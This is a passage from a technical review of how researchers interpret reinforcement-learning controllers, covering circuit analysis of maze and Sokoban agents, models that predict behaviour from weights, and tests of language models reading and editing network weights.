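Circuit analysis tries to explain how a single trained network produces a behaviour, which a link between a network property and the behaviour does not show. It aims to identify the steps of the network's computation, down to the weights that carry them out. Beer did a similar analysis of a controller with 14 neurons. Networks trained by reinforcement learning can have millions of weights, so researchers first have to find which ones to examine.

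### From a quantity to the weights

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a circuit as the smallest part of a network that performs a given task. Formally, it is a loop-free graph of neurons and weighted connections. A recurrent controller fits this definition only if one draws a separate copy of the network for each time step.

The search usually begins with a guess about a quantity that the agent needs to track, such as the position of a goal or a planned move. Researchers then look for this quantity in the network's activity. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train separately on recordings. If g is the list of activations at one place in the network, the probe gives each possible answer k a score

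lₖ = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The numbers in wₖ belong to the probe, not to the controller.

Next, the researchers edit the activity and watch what the agent does. Adding wₖ to g always raises the probe's score for k, by wₖ · wₖ. The test is whether the edit also changes the agent's behaviour, because a network can carry information that it does not use. Finally, the researchers trace the weights that compute the quantity and pass it on. This is the only step that examines the controller's weights rather than its activity.

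According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the field developed in the same order. Researchers first asked whether a network encodes a property, then whether a component causes a behaviour, and then which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour.

### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes split predicted its choice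 with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The network processes an image of the maze with convolutions. A convolution slides a small table of weights, called a kernel, over a grid and computes one value at each position, producing a new grid called a channel. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that track the cheese.

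The researchers tested these 11 channels by replacing their values with values recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. Setting one of the 32,768 values to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. To compare edits, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, of the moves that lead straight to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese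 on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team did not find.

The team also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent seek the cheese more. This result is harder to explain, because if the difference simply measured how strongly the agent pursued the cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit. The experiments show where the network represents the cheese's position and that this representation affects the agent's behaviour, but not which weights compute the position or turn it into moves.

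### Reading plans in Sokoban

Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled board. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. Each of its three layers has 32 channels that match the layout of the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before every move. Its training is "model-free", which means it is not given a model of how moves change the board. Yet it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move, as one would expect if it planned ahead.

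Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For every square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of five options, the four directions or "never", so a probe that reads the 32 activations at one square has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters.

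Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Extending the probes to the eight neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and then a longer, unblocked one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

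Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a network can predict its own moves about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute.

To test whether the agent acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each kind.

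| Route to change | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

### From kernels to moves

These edits show that the plan matters, but not how the network constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process in the weights of a separately trained DRC. They inspected all 96 channels and could read many of them without a probe. Twenty channels show where boxes will move, ten show where the agent will move, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 "path channels". In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

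These labels make the weights interpretable. The kernel from one channel to another has nine weights, one for a square itself and one for each of its neighbours. If both channels stand for "box right", a large weight from the square on the left means that if a box moves right from that square, it will also move right from the current one.

Suppose this weight is 0.9 and the others are zero. A value of 1 on the box's square then produces 0.9 one square to the right after the first pass, 0.81 two squares to the right after the second, and so on. The real network also squeezes and gates these values, but it extends routes in much the same way. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the target, and others pass activity from one direction to another, which makes a route turn. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

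The network computes the first pieces of a route from the image, which passes through two convolutions before the recurrent layers. Because there is no nonlinear function between these convolutions, Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply their weights together with those of the next convolution. The resulting kernels produce activity around boxes, targets and the agent.

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, which erases its last few squares and lets an alternative grow. When several directions compete on one square, their channels inhibit each other and the strongest wins, much like interneurons 8 and 12 in Beer's agent. Separate long-term channels store moves to be made later, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

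The network then converts the plan into an action. The agent-movement channels copy the planned pushes, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. Four other channels pick out the move at the agent's square, another four spread this move across the whole grid, and the final layers turn it into an action.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account. At each step, they erased what the path channels had stored earlier but let the network recompute their values from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. The rate fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 random path channels. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of edit stopped a route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only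 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. Cutting the kernels between "box down" and "box right" left two competing routes active at once.

The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes. A short route usually connects first and then suppresses its rivals, although nothing in the path channels measures length. To check this, the team wrote two unfinished routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one.

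Finally, the team used its account of the network to change the weights. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. In the example above, a weight of 0.9 leaves a signal of only 0.04 after 30 squares, but multiplying the weight by 1.2 gives 1.08, and the signal no longer fades. When the team multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's state by 1.2, the network solved a 40-by-40 level that it had failed before. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the more detailed appendix, 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The final layers fit only the original board size, so on large boards the team replaced them with a small probe that predicts the next move with 77.9% accuracy.

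### What probes and edits can miss

A probe may rely on activity that accompanies the plan but is not part of it. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier Sokoban probes did this, because they gave weight to path channels and also to channels that only correlated with them. The team compared both methods on 10,000 moves, trying each time to change the action the agent was about to take.

| Target of the edit | Success rate |
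|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The comparison supports their argument for the agent's movements, but only weakly for the boxes' movements, where the difference is small and the margins of error overlap. The agent-movement channels succeeded only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and they included moves when it was. The two highest rates are the least informative about planning because those channels lead almost directly to the output, so editing them would control the agent's next move whether or not it had a plan.

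An edit can also work for a reason other than the one the researchers give. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, random vectors changed the agent's route in about 30% of cases, though the rate varied widely between sets of vectors. Some of the successes with the probe's vectors may therefore come from disturbing the short route rather than writing a new plan. This is much less likely for the boxes' routes in layer 3, where random vectors succeeded in only 4.1% of cases. The tests with walls and unfinished routes are more convincing still, because the researchers' explanation predicts a specific and rather odd mistake in each.

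Another concern is that each study examines only one network in detail. Mini and colleagues found similar patterns of choice in more than a dozen maze networks, but they located the 11 channels in only one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for path channels in four more Sokoban networks, using an automatic method that labels a channel by the moves it predicts. All four had long-term and short-term channels and similar kernels for extending routes, and most of them showed clear competition between directions. Labelling the channels first also avoids the problem of neuron order, because researchers can compare the kernels that connect "box right" channels wherever those channels are in each network.

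This is good evidence that the solution is typical of the DRC, but the network's design may favour it. A convolution applies the same weights at every square and passes information only to nearby squares, which suits a plan that spreads across a board. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that other designs might learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues did find evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but did not trace its weights.

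The explanation also leaves out some of the behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan. One could measure how much is missing by programming the described algorithm separately and counting how often it chooses the same move as the network. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they replaced a command neuron with a random switch.

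### A virtual rat

An animal's body has no equivalent of Sokoban's four actions and grid-shaped board, and researchers who simulate one have relied more on methods from neuroscience. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat with 38 controllable joint movements and a camera on its head. They trained one network on four tasks: jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network received no signal indicating which task it was facing. It had a recurrent "core", which learned to predict rewards, and a "policy" module that produced the movements.

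The team used representational similarity analysis to find out what each module represents. They sorted the rat's movements into 50 groups, calculated the average neural activity for each group, and checked whether groups with similar movements also had similar activity. The policy module reflected fast movements and worked similarly across tasks. Activity in the core changed more slowly, over 1 to 10 seconds, and differed more between tasks. The team also found rotating patterns of activity, some in step with running and others with the two taps. Like a search for fixed points, this analysis of rotations describes how the network's state changes but not the connections that produce the change.

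Merel and colleagues then silenced neurons by holding them at their average activity. Silencing 64 of the 128 neurons in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump. Silencing core neurons left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed its target. Replaying recorded activity into the policy module could make the rat spin, though only in some postures. These results fit the division of labour that the designers had built into the modules. Recovering this known division is encouraging, but the methods did not show how any weights produce a jump.

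In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained such a network to imitate freely moving rats and compared its activity with recordings from two brain regions that control movement, the motor cortex and part of the striatum. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. They also trained networks on bodies with altered mass, and these often imitated the rats less well and predicted their neurons less accurately. In an *Author Correction* (2025), the team fixed a software fault, which raised the number of recorded neurons to 2,654 in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex but did not change the conclusions.

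Researchers still use the simulated rat. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) reuses the movement-producing part of a trained imitator as a low-level controller for new tasks. Under a new high-level network, the rat ran with a gait much like a real rat's, while one controlled by a network trained from scratch moved jerkily. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) trains an imitator with hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024, 1,024 and 512 neurons. The connections between the hidden layers alone have about 3.7 million weights, with no board-like layout to help someone label them.

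### Larger worlds and other agents

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes circuit analysis. They describe its standards as still evolving and propose a common framework for evaluating its claims. The open problems they list include incomplete explanations, scaling to larger networks, and transfer to designs other than the transformer, which most language models use. The Sokoban networks are a rare case of detailed circuit work on a different design. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) states that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that work on sequential decisions has stayed within toy environments or static settings.

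Circuit studies of controllers that share a world with other agents are hard to find. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in that area. They suggest using circuit discovery to break down an agent's decisions and editing its network's activity to improve coordination in swarms, but they report no experiments.

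Edits would be harder to interpret in a group, because the edited agent's neighbours would respond to its new movements and change what it senses next. Replaying the neighbours' recorded movements, as Candadai and colleagues did with their "ghost" partners, would isolate the edit's direct effect.

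## Models trained to predict behaviour from weights

Tracing a circuit explains one network, but doing so for thousands of controllers would take far too long, and statistical prediction is quicker. Researchers run many controllers to measure their behaviour, then train a second model, a weight reader, to predict each measurement from the controller's weights. They test the reader on controllers left out of its training. Each controller is one data point, like a photograph used to train an image classifier, so Han and colleagues describe trained weights as a new kind of data.

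Running a simulated agent shows what it does, but predicting its behaviour from its weights is faster. The prediction is also usually a smooth function of the weights, so a program can calculate how it would change with each weight and then adjust all the weights to raise the predicted score.

### Readers that ignore neuron order

Reordering a controller's hidden neurons changes the list of weights but not the policy, so a model trained to predict behaviour from weights should make the same prediction for both lists. For example, a controller might have one sensor with reading v, two hidden tanh neurons and an output that adds their weighted signals. The table lists each hidden neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, in that order.

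| Controller | First neuron | Second neuron | Action at v = −1 | Action at v = 0 | Action at v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 2 | 3, −1, −1 | −0.52 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Neurons reordered | 3, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 2 | −0.52 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Outgoing weights exchanged | 1, 0, −1 | 3, −1, 2 | −1.24 | −1.52 | 1.17 |

A model that takes the six numbers as a plain list gets different inputs for the first two controllers, so it has to learn from examples that the two controllers are equivalent.

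One solution is a reader that applies the same formula to every hidden neuron and adds up the results, so its answer cannot depend on the order of the neurons. If the formula multiplies the incoming weight by the outgoing one, the first two controllers both get 2 − 3 = −1 and the third gets −1 + 6 = 5. In practice, readers learn their formulas. For networks with several layers, *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) describes readers that treat the controller as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, so reordering the neurons preserves the links between layers. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, prove that all the prominent designs of this family can represent the same functions.

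Summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and percentiles of its weights, also ignore the order, but they discard too much. The third controller in the table has the same statistics as the first, yet it turns the other way at v = 0. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) makes this objection to models that use such statistics.

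The other solution is a policy fingerprint. The reader receives the actions that the controller takes in a few chosen test states, called probing states, instead of its weights. With probing states at v = −1, 0 and 1, the fingerprint is the last three columns of the table. It is the same for the first two controllers, and flipping a neuron's signs would not change it. According to *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022), fingerprints do not depend on the controller's architecture, so one reader can compare networks of different sizes.

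The first and third controllers both output 0.46 at v = 0.5, so a fingerprint taken only at that probing state could not distinguish them. Herrmann and colleagues point out that two controllers that carry out the same policy by different mechanisms have the same fingerprint, however many probing states are used. A fingerprint reader therefore learns only how policy leads to behaviour, not how weights determine policy.

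A controller with memory needs sequences of test inputs. Herrmann and colleagues compared six kinds of reader on recurrent networks, including 1,000 trained to generate strings of letters under various rules. The reader that best identified a network's rule chose each new test input based on the network's earlier outputs. They also proved that for some sets of functions this strategy needs exponentially fewer inputs than a fixed list.

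### Scoring policies without running them

Harb, Schaul and colleagues introduced policy fingerprints in *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020). The probing states start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the reader to make its predictions more accurate. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 random controllers for balancing a pole on a cart, ran each for 100 episodes, and discarded any with an average return (total reward per episode) above 30 out of a possible 100. After training a reader on the rest, they took five new random controllers and repeatedly adjusted their weights to raise the predicted return.

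For controllers without hidden neurons, this raised the return to about 70, whether the reader received plain weights or fingerprints. The two are nearly equivalent here, because each action is a weighted sum of the controller's weights. For controllers with a hidden layer of 30 neurons, the reader of plain weights failed, but a reader using 20 probing states brought all five close to the maximum.

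Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, doubted that fingerprints were necessary. Their readers take all the weights as input, and some versions also take the agent's current state and predict the return from there. They trained one on linear controllers for Swimmer, a simulated worm that has to move forward. After about 100 runs, new controllers optimised using the reader's predictions averaged a return of 297, compared with 225 for the best controller the reader had trained on. They report that Harb and colleagues needed a million runs to reach about 180. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fingerprints, because the earlier controllers had hidden neurons and random weights, whereas the linear ones improved as the reader trained. For controllers with hidden layers, Faccio and his co-authors got similar results only in the simplest environments.

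Two years later, two of these researchers adopted fingerprints, which represent a controller by its actions in a set of probing states. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) replaced about 70,000 weights with the controller's actions in 200 such states. Their prediction model was trained only on networks with hidden layers, but it could guide a linear Swimmer controller to a return of 345, close to the best network's 360.

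They also found that very few states can be enough to copy a policy. For Swimmer, a simulated worm, they took three learned probing states, recorded what a near-optimal controller did in each, and trained a new, randomly initialised network on those three examples alone. It achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. The worm never comes close to one of the three states, but training on that example makes the network output positive actions when the worm's state is far from the other two. For Hopper, a one-legged jumper, training on five examples gave a return of 2,200.

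These lists come closer to an explanation than a predicted score does, because a person can read them as three or five instructions. They describe the policy but not how any weight contributes to it. They may also reflect the tasks more than controllers in general, since the team concludes that some popular test environments require only a few crucial actions. For a two-legged walker, the reader needed at least 50 probing states before returns passed 2,000.

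### A small map of policies

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, compress controllers without using any score. They first generate between 10,000 and 100,000 random controllers and keep the 10% whose actions differ most from those of their nearest neighbours. They then train two networks together. The encoder turns a controller's weights into a code of between 1 and 16 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a full set of weights. Training minimises

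L = average of ‖π(s) − π̂(s)‖²

where π(s) is the original controller's action in state s, π̂(s) is the decoded controller's action, and the average is over controllers and sampled states. The decoded weights can be completely different from the original ones as long as the actions match. As a result, nearby codes tend to stand for similar policies, which is not true of nearby weights.

Tenedini and colleagues measured how much performance controllers kept after compression by dividing the performance of the decoded controllers by that of the controllers in the collection. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the largest controllers kept their full performance when compressed to a single number, a reduction of 121,801 to 1. On a task that rewards speed, the same controllers kept 68% to 79% of their performance with one number and about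 all of it with three. For front flips by a simulated running animal, the ratio rose from 0.54 with five numbers to 1.20 with 16, although the uncertainty was large.

They suggest that the number of dimensions needed depends on the environment, not the size of the network. The results partly support this. Three numbers were enough for controllers with about a thousand weights and for those with more than a hundred thousand, but the maps were more complicated for the larger networks, and controllers with about ten weights often did worse.

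The map also covers only the behaviours in the collection. Few random controllers kept the car high on the slope, so the map had little or no space for this behaviour, and a search within it failed to solve the task. This is a serious limitation for mapping foraging or flocking, which random weights rarely produce. Researchers would have to build the map from evolved controllers instead. It would then show which controllers act alike, but researchers would still have to work out what their weights have in common.

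### Predicting success in unfamiliar levels

Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict how well agents generalise, meaning how much reward they collect in levels they did not train on. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In Minigrid, each agent trained in one small maze and was tested on 1,000 levels. In the platform game CoinRun, 3,000 agents each trained on 20 levels and were tested on 500 others.

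The team trained two models to predict agents' scores from their weights. One arranges all the weights in a grid and processes them like an image. The other uses statistics for each layer, such as the variance and percentiles of its weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured scores for agents not used in training.

| Reader | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as an image | 0.941 | 0.423 |
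| Layer statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0.568 means that the CoinRun reader's predictions account for about a third of the variation in scores, so it could roughly separate good agents from bad ones but not rank them reliably. Another problem for the image reader is that neighbouring neurons in a layer, unlike neighbouring pixels, have no special relation.

Moulin and colleagues then added the statistics reader's prediction to PPO's training objective, so that training favoured weights with a high predicted score. In each environment, they trained 30 agents with this change and 30 without it. On average, the agents trained with the change generalised better throughout training. This is useful evidence that the statistics are more than a by-product of good generalisation, because favouring weights with high predicted scores improved it. But the extra term might have helped simply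 by restraining the weights. The paper doesn't report a control using a reader trained on shuffled scores, which would test this.

### Waist and hips in a humanoid's weights

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, collected controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. For each of three motions (walking, dancing and a spin kick), they ran reinforcement learning 750 times and saved eight versions of the network from each run. This gave 6,000 controllers per motion, each with about 33,000 or 40,000 parameters.

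They used the collection to train a diffusion model to generate new controllers. During training, a program adds random noise to compressed weights and the model learns to recover the originals. The trained model then starts from pure noise and produces new weights. To check whether these were slightly altered copies, the team measured how far each generated controller was from its nearest neighbour in the collection, then randomly changed existing controllers by the same amount. The table shows how often the generated controllers and the randomly changed ones completed the motion in simulation.

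| Motion | Trained | Generated | Trained, with matching noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 99.9% | 99.3% | 91.4% |
| Dancing | 99.8% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| Spin kick | 99.7% | 94.3% | 78.3% |

Generated controllers also worked on the real robot. The model evidently captured some structure in the weights that random noise destroys. A tougher comparison would use averages of two versions of a controller saved from the same run, which might also lie close to the collection and work well.

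The analysis most relevant to explanation is a much simpler one of the first layer, which connects each sensor reading to 128 hidden neurons. For each joint reading, Cheng and colleagues averaged the absolute values of these 128 weights, then averaged the results over 50 training runs. The waist joints and the two joints that swing the thighs forwards and backwards had the highest averages, followed by the rest of the legs and then the arms. The order was much the same for all three motions. Cheng and colleagues interpret this order as knowledge of the robot's body, which they call a "kinematic prior".

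The measure suits its purpose because reordering neurons or flipping their signs does not change it, and because the team normalised the inputs, so a joint does not need large weights merely because its readings are small. But a large first-layer weight shows only that a reading strongly affects the hidden neurons, and later layers may cancel that effect. Replacing each joint's reading with noise and measuring how often the robot falls would test its importance directly. Cheng and colleagues report no such test and acknowledge that their analysis is mostly limited to the first layer.

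To check whether the pattern depends on the training method, the study trained 50 new networks per motion to imitate the actions of existing ones. Their joint averages were nearly the same as the originals'. However, each imitator started from the same initial weights as its teacher and learned from the teacher's actions, which weakens this evidence. Imitators with new initial weights would be more independent. Attributing the pattern to the body would also require a second robot with different proportions, and the study used only one.

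### What a reader's accuracy depends on

A model that accurately predicts behaviour from weights may be using traces of the training run. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) notes that compressed weights can predict a network's training time and settings as well as its accuracy. When Herrmann and colleagues plotted the raw weights of networks that classify digits, the nine versions saved from each run formed small clusters. If some of those versions are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can do well by matching each test network to versions from the same run.

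Holding out entire runs prevents this, and holding out entire tasks is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues held out tasks when they trained their compressed descriptions of networks, although the final predictors trained on half of the held-out set. Moulin and colleagues do not say whether agents from the same Minigrid maze could appear on both sides of their split. If they could, the reader might have learned which mazes produce poor agents. They also do not compare the reader with a simpler predictor, such as the agent's score in its own training levels. If that score predicted behaviour as well, the weights would add little information.

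Another control is to change the weights without changing the function, then check whether the reader's prediction changes. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) does this for readers of networks that store images, because accuracy on the original weights cannot show whether a reader depends on the function or on how the weights encode it. A fingerprint reader passes automatically, as do layer statistics if the neurons are only reordered. The image-like reader of Moulin and colleagues could fail, but they do not report this test, which would take only a few lines of code.

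Passing these controls would still not make a reader transferable. If a controller is moved to a heavier body and the agent now falls over, the reader's prediction stays the same unless it also receives a description of the body and the world. None of these studies of controllers tested a reader on an unfamiliar body. Moulin and colleagues trained a separate reader for each environment, and the useful statistics included some from the first layer in Minigrid but none from that layer in CoinRun. They tested only controllers trained with PPO, so it is unknown whether either reader would work on evolved ones. Transfer succeeded with the linear Swimmer controller, but only to another architecture.

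All the controllers in these studies also act alone. To predict whether a group will flock, a model would need the weights or fingerprints of many agents together as input, and its prediction would have to stay the same when the agents, or the neurons within each agent, are reordered.

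## Language models that read, repair and write controllers

A weight reader has to train on many controllers before it can predict anything about a new one. A general-purpose language model can skip this step because its earlier training covered neural networks, games and programming. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text. They asked it to explain what a network did, repair it, or write the weights for a new one. They call this weight-space programming, and the language model writes the new weights itself, without an optimiser.

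Each line of the printout lists the weights from one input or neuron to every neuron in the next layer. The replies are also text, and a line such as "w2[3,17] = 1.25" changes one weight.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the MIT team's results for controllers. Astra was shown four networks that play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid, and it named each network's game without a list of candidates. It also repaired a controller for a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. The repair changed 3.5% of the controller's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Astra also wrote networks for three miniature Atari games from their rules and source code, with no training and no test games. The table compares their scores with those of networks the team trained by reinforcement learning (PPO).

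| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The Breakout result is less impressive than it looks because the trained networks probably played poorly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-tuned PPO network that scored about 679, though possibly under different conditions. The MIT team also edited a small language model in this way and raised its score on mathematics problems.

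### Naming the game

Most of the MIT team's tests had one to four attempts, and the post gives no grading rules. Kundu set the grading rules in advance, trained new networks and put similar questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the networks play Atari games by reading the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of the picture. All four have 128 inputs, 18 outputs and 13,586 weights, so Claude could not identify the game from the network's shape. It named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts: all five for Pong, all five for Freeway, four for Breakout and none for Ms. Pac-Man. Its stated confidence averaged 0.71 when it was right and 0.23 when it was wrong.

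Claude used both the controllers' parameters and what it recalled about the games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road by moving up, Claude pointed out that every action containing "up" had a large positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights, then recalled from published tables what those bytes hold, such as the ball's horizontal position. Nobody publishes such a table for the sensors of an agent in a researcher's own simulation, although the researcher could supply one.

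Kundu also included ten untrained networks across several tests, and Claude identified all ten as untrained. It noticed, for example, that their weights were within the range a common software library uses for random starting values.

The classic-control tests went much worse. Kundu trained controllers for four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). To hide the task, Kundu padded every network with unused inputs and outputs. In 47 of 56 attempts, Claude named the benchmark that matched the padded network's shape. The first padding gave every network eight inputs and four outputs, the normal shape for LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. The second gave them ten inputs and five outputs, which matched a different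 benchmark, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28.

With the second padding, Claude was right in all seven replies that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that did not. One of the correct replies was well reasoned. If an input is always zero, training never changes its weights, so they keep their initial pattern. Claude looked for rows that still had this pattern, concluded that only six inputs were in use and identified Acrobot. Claude can read such a network, but it usually accepted the first familiar match.

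Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, argues that this is typical. Ahmed had Claude Opus 5.5 examine image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly worked out from stored averages that one network had received only about three training updates. But it mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for networks trained on CIFAR-10, an image collection with the same number of classes.

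Ahmed's most informative test used a real CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-10's standard order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new positions but still interpreted the outputs in the standard order, and every pair of classes it discussed was wrong. Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic, mostly in the first and last layers, with memories of familiar datasets, and does not trace signals through the network. The evidence comes from image classifiers and mostly from single runs, but the conclusion fits Kundu's results for controllers.

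The weights do make a difference. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the MIT team's naming test, Astra and Claude each got 12 of 12 right, and both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. It is unclear how much of the network they used. In these game networks, every first-layer weight belongs to one square of the grid and one kind of object. A simple heatmap of that layer shows Breakout's paddle as a row and Pac-Man's maze as corridors, so a person can see them too.

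Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original test. Astra recovered the layout every time but mostly missed the rules. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action that hits them. It did better in one of three attempts at a shooting game in which the agent never leaves the middle row. Because the actions "up" and "down" still had strong weights, Astra correctly inferred that they must fire at something. Understanding why an agent forages depends at least as much on knowing what its actions do as on knowing where the food is.

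### Recovering a whole program

A correct name may come from a lucky guess or a familiar shape. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, avoids this problem by asking for the network's behaviour itself. The networks play a repeated game in which each of two players chooses one of two moves every round. Each network has three inputs, which give the opponent's last move and mark the first round, and 32 recurrent neurons:

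hₜ = relu(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input in round t, hₜ is the neurons' activity, and relu replaces negative values with zero. The network has two output neurons, one for each move, and 1,218 weights and biases in all. It can store information about earlier rounds only in h.

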